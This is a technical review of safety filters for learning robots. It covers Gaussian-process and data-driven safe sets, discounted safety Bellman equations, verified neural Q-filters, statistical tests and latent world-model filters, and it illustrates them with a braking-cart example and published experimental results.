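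Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, include model errors in the HJ computation. They train several neural networks on the same motion data. Each network predicts one part of the motion that depends only on the state and another that is multiplied by the action. For each part, they use the average prediction as the model and a multiple of the spread between the networks' predictions as the error bound.

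If the error bound is so wide that braking might either help or harm, the safest action in the worst-case calculation is not to brake. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a small wheeled robot, where it was safe without being overly restrictive. The guarantee holds only if the true errors stay within the bound, and Wang and colleagues call the spread of the networks' predictions a heuristic measure. Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong.

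### From one state to a whole run

A 95% interval in each state does not give a 95% chance that the robot stays safe. If a run passed through 20 states with independent errors, all 20 intervals would be correct only 36% of the time. Errors in neighbouring states are usually correlated, which makes the real figure higher, but an engineer cannot work out how much higher from the per-state probability alone.

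*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) chooses the error bound so that the probability applies to the whole safe set. The method draws many possible versions of the dynamics from the Gaussian process and records each version's largest error anywhere on the grid. For a 90% guarantee, the bound must cover this largest error in about 90% of the draws.

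In their first example, the velocity has two components. An ellipse of 2.15 standard deviations would contain the true velocity with 90% probability for one state and action. The ellipse had to extend 4.73 standard deviations to contain it for all 15,129 state-action combinations on the grid at once. A more conservative formula, which also covers the states between grid points, required 6.45. These probabilities hold only if the Gaussian process is a suitable description of the system.

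A run also involves many decisions, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* gives each step a small risk allowance and proves that the total risk is at most their sum. For a total risk of 1% over an hour at ten steps per second, each step may have a risk of only about 3 in 10 million. With a normal distribution, this requires an interval of about five standard deviations instead of two. The guarantee then relies on the far tails of the distribution, where there is hardly any data to check it. The method can also cover an unlimited time if the allowances shrink from step to step, but the filter then becomes stricter the longer the robot runs. The method also assumes that the engineer already knows a set in which the override controller keeps the system safe.

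Many predictive controllers assume the worst error separately at every step. This is safe if the error bound is correct, but it can be far too cautious. A worn wheel, for example, may pull a robot left or right, but it will not switch sides from one step to the next. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, avoid this by drawing complete functions from the Gaussian process and simulating the robot under each one. They calculate how many functions are needed for at least one to be close to the true dynamics everywhere, then add a margin around each simulated path to cover the remaining difference.

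If each draw had a 1% chance of being close enough, the formula would require about 370 draws for a 95% guarantee. The guarantee covers the whole trajectory, even if the true dynamics are not a typical draw from the Gaussian process. It requires a known limit on the complexity of the unknown function, measured in a way that depends on the kernel. An engineer who can't justify a disturbance bound may find this limit just as hard to justify.

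### When to leave the set alone

Updating a safe set can make a robot less safe. In the second quadrotor experiment, the initial set was cautious and the measurements agreed with its bound, but the first update produced a set that was too large. A little data can give a misleading estimate of the disturbance and how quickly it varies between states. A larger set also lets the robot enter states where it has no data, so the robot may first test the new bound where a mistake is most dangerous.

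An update that shrinks the safe set carries a different risk, because the robot may already be outside the new set. Suppose the cart is 6 m from the wall and approaching it at 4 m/s, which is safe under a bound of 0.5 m/s². If the software then raises the bound to 0.8 m/s², the cart needs 6.67 m to stop and is outside its safe set. Keeping the old set would not help, since the slope is there either way, but the new set gives no guarantee for a cart already outside it. The safest time for either kind of update is therefore while the robot is at rest, or at least deep inside both sets.

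A fixed set is preferable if a cautious bound leaves enough room for the task, or if conditions may change faster than the robot can collect data. Fisac and colleagues suggest giving older measurements less weight when conditions change slowly, but this would not have helped with a fan that someone had just switched on. The third quadrotor experiment kept the set fixed and still benefited from online validation, so an engineer can use the check without risking an update. Updating becomes worthwhile when the cautious set rules out the task, for example by forbidding low flight when a quadrotor has to land.

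In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai update the safe set at every step. They train an override policy in simulation for a range of masses and other physical parameters. While the robot is running, the software estimates these parameters and uses the estimates to simulate the override policy from the current state. If the simulated robot keeps a sufficient margin, the software allows any action. The method needs no grid, so it worked for a simulated quadrotor with eight state variables and a robotic arm with six.

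The approach suits a robot arm that picks up objects of unknown weight, because its estimate of the weight can improve within a few movements. It assumes that wrong parameters are the main source of error, although the tests also included some unmodelled noise. An overconfident estimate would make the filter too permissive, like the quadrotor's second safe set. A learned override policy also has no proof of safety.

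### Safe sets from recorded trajectories

Some recent methods skip the model and compute the safe set from recorded motion. They rely on the fact that the dynamics enter the HJ equation in only one place, called the Hamiltonian. Without disturbances, it is the fastest rate at which any action can raise V by moving the state:

H = max over u of ∇V · F(x, u)

If a computation replaces H with a lower bound on H, the resulting values are also lower bounds, so the computed safe set lies inside the true one. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) computes such a bound from recorded states, actions and resulting velocities. The method assumes a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the velocity can vary with the state under the same action.

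Suppose the cart has measured that full braking slows it by 1.2 m/s² in one place, and the engineer knows that this figure changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre of track. Then full braking at the same speed must deliver at least 0.9 m/s² anywhere within 3 m. The general formula applies this reasoning to every recorded state xᵢ with velocity ẋᵢ and keeps the best result:

Ĥ = max over i of { ∇V · ẋᵢ − L·|x − xᵢ|·|∇V| }

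The second term bounds how much worse the velocity's effect on V could be at x than at xᵢ. This term is large far from all the data, so the method treats states there as dangerous.

A robot can also use this method to enlarge its safe set in stages. It starts in a small region where a known override controller works, collects data there, computes a larger set, and repeats. Unlike the quadrotor's Gaussian-process sets, every intermediate set is safe if the Lipschitz constant is correct. Choi and colleagues tested this on a simulated tiltrotor, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward. After 20 rounds of one-second experiments, the computed set covered 51.6% of the true safe set, and no experiment had left the safe region. Each round took about 40 minutes to compute for a model with three state variables.

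The Lipschitz constant is the weak point. An estimate from data may be too low if there is a sudden change somewhere the robot has not visited, such as at the edge of a wet patch. But a single constant large enough to cover the most abrupt change anywhere in the state space makes the safe set small everywhere.

Kim and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with the local uncertainty of a Gaussian process. In their first example, this recovered 68% to 79% of the true safe set, depending on the required probability, compared with 51% for the Lipschitz method. In a second example with random polynomial dynamics, it recovered 92%, compared with 11% for the Lipschitz method. The Lipschitz method had an advantage in the comparison because it received a constant computed from the true dynamics. However, a different kernel reduced the 92% to 57%, and both methods used data without noise.

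Knowing the form of the equations makes the data more useful. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (Liu, Cho and Choi, 2026) assumes that the dynamics are a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights. For the cart, the weights might be the strength of the brakes and the steepness of a uniform slope. A measurement anywhere on the track then improves the estimate everywhere. The method allows noisy velocity measurements and gives a probability for the whole safe set, given a Gaussian prior on the weights. The paper's examples include a lunar lander with six state variables. If the track had a wet patch that the chosen functions couldn't represent, the stated probability would no longer apply.

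*Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) constructs invariant sets for a predictive controller from only one recorded trajectory. It assumes a known, bounded set that contains all the noise, whether in the motion or the measurements, so the engineer still has to choose a bound.

### Robust CBFs and disturbance budgets

Robust CBFs face the same choice. Tightening the CBF condition, the common approach, requires a known limit on the disturbance or estimation error. According to Oh and colleagues, other versions search for the worst disturbance at each step, which is less cautious but requires a formula for how the disturbance enters the dynamics. Their maximal robust CBFs don't need this formula, but still assume that the disturbance stays within a known set. Data-driven versions typically still start from an approximate model and a known limit on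 its error.

A limit on the disturbance at each moment describes short, violent gusts poorly. The limit must be as large as the strongest gust, and the worst-case calculation then assumes that this gust never stops. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) instead limits the total effort of the disturbance over time. Its function J(x) is the smallest total effort that could make the system fail under a given override controller. The filter hands control to this controller when J falls to a chosen budget D.

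For the cart, let the effort be the size of the disturbance added up over time, which is the total change in speed it causes. A cart under full braking can stop from a speed of 2√p, so a sudden push causes a crash only if it raises the speed above this value:

J = 2√p − v

When the cart is 9 m from the wall and approaching it at 4 m/s, J is 2 m/s. A gust of 10 m/s² that lasts 0.1 s adds only 1 m/s, so the cart can still stop. With an ordinary disturbance bound, the engineer would have to allow for a gust of 10 m/s² that never ends. That is five times the deceleration the brakes can produce, so no approaching cart would count as safe.

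The budget is less suitable for the steady slope from the beginning of this section. At 25 m and 8 m/s, J is also 2 m/s, but on a slope that adds 0.8 m/s² the cart needs 26.7 m to stop. Stopping would take almost 7 seconds, during which the slope would add a total of 5.3 m/s. A small error that never ends eventually exceeds any budget, so an engineer needs to know which kind of error to expect before choosing between the two descriptions.

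So and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated crowd whose members could briefly swerve toward the robot. Robust HJ filters with small disturbance bounds allowed too many collisions, and those with large bounds often kept the robot from reaching its goal. The effort-based filter balanced safety and progress better than the robust filters did at any bound tested. It also performed best on a real four-legged robot that had to avoid a small drone. The simulated drone flew straight during training, but the real one kept turning toward the robot at random during the test.

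Because these systems are too large for J to be computed exactly, So and colleagues approximated it with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Their safety proofs apply to the exact function and do not automatically extend to the learned approximation.

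## Safe sets approximated by neural networks

A neural network can replace the grid of an HJ solver by taking the state as input and returning an estimate of V. Its size hardly depends on the number of state variables. With two hidden layers of 256 units, it has about 67,000 parameters for the cart and about 69,000 for a drone with twelve state variables.

Researchers have no correct values of V to train the network on, because computing those values is the original problem. They instead train it so that its output in each state is consistent with its outputs in the states that can follow.

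### The discounted safety Bellman equation

The recursion for V has wrong solutions, such as the function that equals −1 everywhere. A grid solver avoids them by starting from the margin function g. A network starts with random outputs, and correcting its output in one state also changes its outputs in others, so it may converge to a wrong solution.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor γ, which *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets as the probability that a run continues after each step. If the run ends now, its smallest margin is the present one, g(x). If it continues, the ordinary recursion applies. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the discounted safety Bellman equation, here without disturbances:

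V(x) = (1 − γ)·g(x) + γ·min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

If two guesses for V differ by at most 1 m in every state, they differ by at most γ metres after one pass and γⁿ metres after n passes. This is because taking the maximum over actions and then the minimum with g cannot increase the difference, and the factor γ shrinks it. Every starting guess therefore leads to the same solution. The function that equals −1 everywhere no longer satisfies the equation. In a state with a margin of 3 m and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.03 − 0.99 = −0.96, so the next pass raises the value from −1 to −0.96.

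Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, had already used discounting to obtain a unique solution. The 2019 paper connected the idea to Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(x, u) for each action. After a step from x to x′, the learner computes the target

y = (1 − γ)·g(x) + γ·min{ g(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

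and moves Q(x, u) part of the way toward y. It needs only the recorded state, action, margin and next state, so it can learn without a model and from data that any controller produced. Fisac and colleagues checked the results against known solutions and then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extended the method to tasks in which the system must reach a goal without failing on the way, and proved that Q-learning converges under conditions like those for ordinary rewards. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies a discounted equation of this kind to cars. Such convergence results concern exact updates or tables of values, so a neural network may still fail to converge.

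### How discounting enlarges the set

The discounted values are too high. Each step mixes in some of the present margin, which is never smaller than the true V, so the error always makes states look safer than they are. For the cart at 4 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s, the exact solutions of the discounted equation are:

| γ | Value at 3 m | Distance the set requires | Passes to halve an error |
|---|---|---|---|
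| 0.9 | 0.90 m | 2.10 m | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 m | 2.85 m | 14 |
| 0.99 | −0.73 m | 3.73 m | 69 |
| 0.999 | −0.97 m | 3.97 m | 693 |
| No discounting | −1 m | 4 m | No guarantee |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a cart that is certain to crash in one second counts as safe. Even with γ = 0.99, a filter that intervenes only when the cart is 3.73 m from the wall lets it crash at about 1 m/s. A γ closer to 1 reduces this bias but slows learning, so many implementations raise γ during training.

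In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024), Sue, Choudhary and colleagues keep the usual sum of rewards but make the crash penalty grow over time to cancel the discounting. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 points at the start of an episode and about 15,200 after 500 steps. In theory, the optimal value is then positive in every safe state and negative in every state where a crash is unavoidable. The penalty would grow without limit in an endless run, so the method needs a fixed episode length.

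*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the 2019 equation for adding the discount ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) looks for a discounted equation that keeps the exact meaning of reachability. One simple way to preserve the set is to multiply the margin t steps from now by γᵗ. This factor never changes the margin's sign, so doomed states have negative values for any γ. However, over an unlimited horizon every safe state has the value zero, and with γ = 0.9 the margin of a crash 50 steps away shrinks to 0.5% of its size, so a network would have to distinguish tiny negative values from zero.

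### DeepReach and ISAACS

If a model is available, training doesn't need recorded motion. In DeepReach (2021), Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin trained a network on the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. Training samples random states and times, computes the network's derivatives there, and measures how much the network violates the inequality. It reduces these violations while keeping V equal to g at the end of the horizon. It starts near that end and gradually works backwards, as a grid solver does.

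DeepReach avoids the bias from discounting because it uses a finite horizon, but it requires a formula for the dynamics to find the best action and worst disturbance in each sampled state. A small average violation is also weak evidence of a small error in any one state, since errors near the end of the horizon can spread to earlier times.

ISAACS (2023), by Kai-Chieh Hsu, Duy Nguyen and Jaime Fisac, accounts for disturbances by training a controller against a learned adversary, while a third network estimates the value of the game between them. If the adversary never finds the most harmful disturbance, the controller never learns to withstand it and the estimated values are too high.

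Ganai and colleagues list results for adversarial training with five state variables. By 2026, Oh and colleagues had used it for their four-legged robot, which has 36 state variables. Without an adversary, the largest state in Ganai and colleagues' table has 112 variables and is based on lidar readings.

### Learned control barrier functions

A network can also learn a CBF h. Training typically penalises it for violating three conditions in sampled states:

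- h is negative in failure states.
- h is nonnegative in states that the engineer knows to be safe.
- Wherever h is nonnegative, some allowed action satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Without the second condition, the network could satisfy the other two by making h negative everywhere, which leaves an empty safe set. Expert demonstrations can supply the safe states, a technique that Guerrier and colleagues emphasize in their survey. But the experts may have visited only a small part of the maximal safe set, and checking the third condition usually requires a model.

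Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, needed neither demonstrations nor a model. They trained one network to estimate V and another to estimate how fast V changes under each action. The second network learns a vector a(x) that describes the effect of the action, and a number b(x), the highest rate of change that any allowed action can achieve. The filter then finds the closest action to the proposed one that satisfies

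a(x)·u − max over u′ of a(x)·u′ + b(x) + αV(x) ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant.

For the cart at 6 m and 4 m/s, perfectly trained networks would return V = 2, a = −2 and b = 0. With α = 1, the condition is −2u − 4 + 2 ≥ 0, so the cart must brake at 1 m/s² or more. The handmade CBF gives the same answer, but the learner is not given the cart's equations. It does assume the dynamics are linear in the action.

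During training, Kim and Kim raised the discount factor from about 0.905 to 0.9999 per step. They proved that each network's updates converge if the other network stays fixed, although in practice both change together. On a system like the cart, with a wall on each side, the learned values matched the exact solution for time steps from 0.005 to 0.1 seconds.

They then counted how often the trained filter found no action that satisfied its condition. In a million calls on each system, this never happened on the cart-like system or two inverted pendulums, but it happened 0.23% of the time on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In such cases the filter applies the action that should raise V fastest. The networks' outputs are therefore rarely inconsistent, but this doesn't show that the set is safe, because the filter would also find an action every time if the network overestimated V everywhere.

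On the double pendulum and Hopper, task policies trained with the filter failed much less often than the baselines and earned higher rewards sooner. A switching filter based on the same networks did worse. The filter learns from data collected while it is running, so it cannot prevent all early failures.

### Small errors near the boundary

If a network overestimates V by 1 cm at the boundary, the filter lets the cart get 1 cm too close to the wall to stop in time, and the cart hits it at 0.2 m/s. An overestimate of 25 cm leads to a crash at 1 m/s. An error of 5 m may be harmless when the cart is 100 m from the wall. Training usually minimises an average error, and the states near the boundary may contribute very little to it.

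A buffer helps, but it does not make the learned set controlled-invariant. Suppose the network's error is known never to exceed 1 cm. The override controller chooses the action with the highest estimated next value. The estimate for this action might be 1 cm too high and the estimate for the best action 1 cm too low, so V could fall by 2 cm in one step. At ten steps a second, the cart could lose up to 20 cm of spare distance per second even while the override controller is active.

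In practice, engineers don't know the largest error. Sue and colleagues raise the threshold at which their filter intervenes until it works well in tests, and acknowledge that it loses its guarantee when the learned values are not optimal. In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) found such errors on all four test systems. Networks trained with the discounted equation classified parts of the hazards as safe.

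### Proving that the network is safe

Li and colleagues repair this by proving two properties of the finished network. With nonnegative values meaning safe, they are:

1. If Q(x, u) ≥ 0, then x is not a failure state.
2. If Q(x, u) ≥ 0, then the next state x′ has an action u′ with Q(x′, u′) ≥ 0.

If both properties hold, a filter that allows only actions with Q ≥ 0 keeps the system safe forever, by the same induction as for any safety filter. This is true even if the values are inaccurate, so discounting and training errors can make the set smaller than necessary but can't make the filter unsafe.

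Testing many states would not prove the properties, because a violation could lie between the tested states. Li and colleagues use networks whose hidden units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, each layer is linear. A solver can therefore treat whether each unit is active as a yes-or-no variable and search all patterns for a violation. If it finds none, the property holds everywhere in the region. For the second property, a separate policy network suggests an action u′, and showing that u′ works proves that a suitable action exists.

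When the solver finds a violation, the network trains on it and the check starts again. This can shrink the safe set until nothing remains, which happened to an ordinary network on two of the four systems even before the final verification. The researchers avoided the collapse with a network that multiplies features of the state by features of the action, which matches the way actions affect V. The sizes of the resulting safe sets, as the paper measures them, were:

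| System | Ordinary network, verified | New network, before final verification | New network, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass on a line | 0 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Point mass in a plane | 0 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Wheeled robot | 0 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Robot arm | 0 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The proof covers every state, but the systems were small. The robot arm has four state variables and two actions, so a grid could handle it too. The network's two branches have 128 hidden units in total, which allows up to 2¹²⁸ activation patterns, although the solver can rule out most of them early. Larger networks quickly become harder to verify. The filter can run without a model, but proving the second property requires one to compute x′. This version also leaves out disturbances.

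### Statistical tests

For larger systems, an engineer can instead draw N states at random from the learned set, run the override controller from each one and count the failures. If a fraction ε of the set led to failure, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − ε)ᴺ. If none of 4,603 runs fails, the engineer can say with 99% confidence that less than 0.1% of the set leads to failure.

This calculation works for any number of state variables and any kind of network. It requires independent samples and runs long enough to reveal a failure. The engineer must also choose the threshold for V before drawing the final sample, because trying many thresholds on the same runs makes it more likely that one will pass by luck.

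The guarantee concerns states drawn at random, which is not how a filtered system visits them. Suppose the learned set extends up to 50 m from the wall at each speed and includes a strip 1 cm wide at its edge where a crash is unavoidable. The strip makes up 0.02% of the set, so the test would miss it about 40% of the time. Yet a task policy that always accelerates toward the wall would drive the cart into the strip in every run.

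Drawing more samples near the boundary makes such errors easier to find. The engineer can also test complete runs with the filter and task policy together. This bounds the failure rate in use, but only for that task policy and similar starting states, so the main advantage of a safety filter, that it works with any learner, is lost.

### Simulating a learned override controller

With a good model, a filter can simulate the learned override controller before allowing an action, as described in "How an override controller can make any learning algorithm safe". Errors in the network then make the filter more restrictive but not unsafe. ISAACS combines its learned controller with a similar check that also accounts for disturbances.

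*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* trains the override controller to make the filter's safe set as large as possible. A run that reaches a small, proven safe set after N steps scores βᴺ, with β slightly below 1, and a run that fails scores 0. The controller therefore learns to reach this set quickly, so more states pass the filter's check within the time it simulates.

The paper proves that the filter keeps the system safe with any task policy if the model is exact, there are no disturbances, and the system starts in the set. On a vehicle with three state variables, the learned set covered 98% of the maximal safe set in the cross-section that the researchers compared with an HJ solution.

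Their largest test used a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It had to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross, so following the path perfectly was impossible. The results over 10,000 episodes per method were:

| Method | Typical position error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Large penalty, no filter | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| High-order CBF | 3.71 m | 100% |
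| Model predictive shielding | 1.99 m | 100% |
| New filter, handmade override controller | 1.34 m | 100% |
| New filter, learned override controller | 0.59 m | 100% |

The learned controller could recover from 84% of the relevant test states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. This gave the task policy more room to follow the loop.

Training the override controller took 40 minutes on one graphics card, and training the task policy took almost 13 hours. After training, each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two walls raised the number of constraints from 110 to 312, but raised the decision time only to 0.82 milliseconds. The most computationally demanding part of the simulation scales with the cube of the number of state variables, so doubling the variables requires about eight times as much computation for that part. The computation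 for a grid grows exponentially, which is much faster.

### A robot hand without a proof

Some systems are too complicated to verify and so hard to predict that simulation can't show whether an action is safe. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a 16-joint robot hand that moves objects such as a wineglass or a knife into requested positions. Dropping the object counts as failure, and whether it slips can depend on small details of how the fingers touch it.

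The filter is a network that adds a correction to every action of a fixed task policy, without learning a safe set. Training rewards the network with up to one point for each time step before the object is dropped, and with less if the correction is large, so it learns to hold the object for as long as possible while changing the policy's actions little. The weight on correction size is adjustable and is also an input to the network, so the operator can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining it.

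In simulation with a rubber duck, Chuang and colleagues compared it with filters based on the discounted safety Bellman equation:

| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Learned correction | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| HJ, gradual | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| HJ, switching | 79.3% | 8.2% |

The gradual HJ filter prevented about as many drops but interfered more with the task. Chuang and colleagues suggest that drops are hard to predict, which favours a filter that slightly corrects every action over one that must predict when an action is dangerous.

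On the real hand, with cameras tracking the object's position, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempted goals, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With a policy that used only a depth camera, drops fell by a smaller proportion, from 88 to 46, mostly because the filter did little for the wineglass ("Safe sets over images and text" covers filters that work from images).

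The filter was less useful on tasks it was not trained for. When the hand had to pick up the duck and set it upright, it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. In the main test with the tracking cameras, the hand with the filter still dropped an object about once every 50 minutes.

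## Safe sets over images and text

For the cart, the failure set is p < 0. No such formula exists for a robot that must pick up an open bag of candy without spilling any. The state would have to include the shape of the bag and the position of every piece of candy, and the engineer would need a model of how fingers, plastic and candy push against each other. But anyone can see from a photograph whether candy has spilled on the table.

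Latent safety filters use such judgements instead of the formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built one by running HJ reachability inside a learned model of what the robot's cameras show.

### Reachability inside a learned model

1. The robot records camera images and its own actions, including some failures. People label the images that show a failure.
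2. A world model learns from the recordings. Its encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and its dynamics model predicts the next latent state from z and the action.
3. A classifier g(z) learns from the labels to output a negative number for failures and a positive one otherwise. It takes the place of the margin function.
4. Reinforcement learning estimates the safety value function V and trains an override controller, using the discounted safety Bellman equation. All of this practice takes place inside the world model, so it spills no real candy.
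5. While the robot works, a switching filter checks whether V is above a small threshold in the latent state that the world model predicts for the proposed action.

The candy robot's latent state has 98,304 numbers, so V has to be a neural network.

The classifier alone would not be enough, because it detects a failure only after it has happened. In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one recording, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, after the red blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when the robot had pushed the red blocks so hard that nothing could stop them from falling.

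### Blocks and candy

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. They chose 250 states from which the exact controller avoids the obstacle. The override controller that worked from images avoided it from 240 of them, compared with 246 for one that learned from the true state. When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

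On the block task, the task policy alone knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 runs, although its training had penalised this. With the filter, it knocked one over in 20% of runs, and the success rate rose from 64% to 80%. A filter that estimated the risk of failure instead was hard to tune. Its stricter setting still let blocks fall in 22% of runs and left the task unfinished in 70%.

For the real robot, the researchers recorded 1,000 random movement sequences, 150 clean lifts of a bag of Skittles and 150 spills. They also deliberately trained a bad task policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the candy in. Without the seal, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled candy in 4, and in 3 of those only one Skittle fell out. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs, both with and without the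 filter.

The same filter also worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder handled the new bags but that the dynamics model could not predict how they would move.

### What the compressed state leaves out

The override argument holds only if the filter has enough information about the state to identify dangerous actions. In a latent filter, that information depends on what the cameras capture and what the encoder keeps.

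Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot that held a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax became hotter than 72 °C. It failed in 17 of 20 trials with only a colour camera, but never failed with an additional infrared camera. An ordinary accuracy test might have missed the problem, because a simple classifier labelled 87% of the encoded colour images correctly. Its accuracy was only 63% when safe and overheated wax counted equally, and guessing would give 50%.

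In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera shows a spill only after it has happened. The camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that spilled rice. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, this happened only once. Kim and colleagues also found that training with extra sensors can make a robot safer, though more cautious, even if it later has only a camera.

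A latent safety filter can be unable to detect that its encoder has dropped information needed to judge safety. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a two-variable system whose encoder keeps only one variable. The hidden variable has no effect on the visible one, but it grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero, and its growth makes the system less safe. Two runs can then have identical latent states forever, and the world model predicts both without error, while one stays safe and the other moves further into failure. No monitor that uses only latent states and actions can tell the two runs apart.

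If the hidden variable decays, a guarantee for the latent state can carry over to the real system, reduced by two margins. The first covers errors in the latent dynamics, and the second covers how much safety can vary among real states that share a latent state. Calculating the second margin requires the true state, which engineers of camera-based robots usually lack.

### A classifier does not measure distance

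The labels only record whether a failure has happened, so the classifier learns little about how close a safe state is to failure. Suppose a perfect classifier outputs 1 when the cart is in front of the wall and −1 when the cart is past it. Without discounting, V is then 1 wherever the spare distance is nonnegative and −1 everywhere else. A CBF filter that lets V fall by at most a tenth per step would act as late as a least-restrictive filter.

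Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, address this by penalising the classifier for changing too steeply between safe and failed examples, which requires no extra labels. They also train V on the task policy's actions as well as the override controller's, since a CBF filter has to judge actions close to the proposed one. They tested the filters on the candy task, with 20 runs from each of three starting positions:

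| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF, smoothed classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter stopped every spill but usually left the robot unable to lift the bag. The CBF filter with the smoothed classifier steered the robot toward a safer grasp. Even so, a true spill rate of almost 5% could still produce 60 runs without a spill.

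### New failures and new robots

A latent filter normally protects against one kind of failure on one robot. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify the failure with an image while the robot is running. To support this, it treats images from the recordings as potential failures during training.

*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained a single filter on four simulated two-armed robots and tested it on a fifth, leaving out each of the five robots in turn. The robots had to avoid an added obstacle, so a computed distance could serve as the margin without a classifier. Without the filter, 64.1% of runs had a collision. The filter reduced this to 39.8% on the robots it was trained on and 49.8% on the robots left out. On one of the five robots, however, the filter trained on the other four raised the collision rate from 51.6% to 56.0%.

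These rates are still high, and discounting may be part of the reason. The filter makes 25 decisions per second and uses a discount factor of 0.9, so a collision one second away has only about 7% of its full weight.

### Predictions about unfamiliar situations

World models can also make confident predictions about situations that their training data do not cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the recordings never showed a car entering one of two forbidden regions. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place when it entered that region. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

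Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. The override controller then learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with theirs. The share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%.

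Disagreement between networks is not a reliable warning, though. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery region where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks showed no unusual disagreement, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. Their filter then finds the lowest V within a radius of its next prediction, and this radius grows when recent predictions have been poor. With this filter, the car turned away in time.

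They also tested the method on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images reached the world model late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of three earlier filters. Like the online validation on the quadrotor, this check responds only after an error, which may be too late.

### What conformal guarantees cover

Several of these methods use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold by ranking examples. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) takes 598 dangerous actions held out of training, ranks them by the danger score a filter gives them, and sets the threshold at the 11th lowest score. If a new dangerous action comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking, so its probability of scoring below the threshold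 and passing the filter is at most 11/599, or just under 2%.

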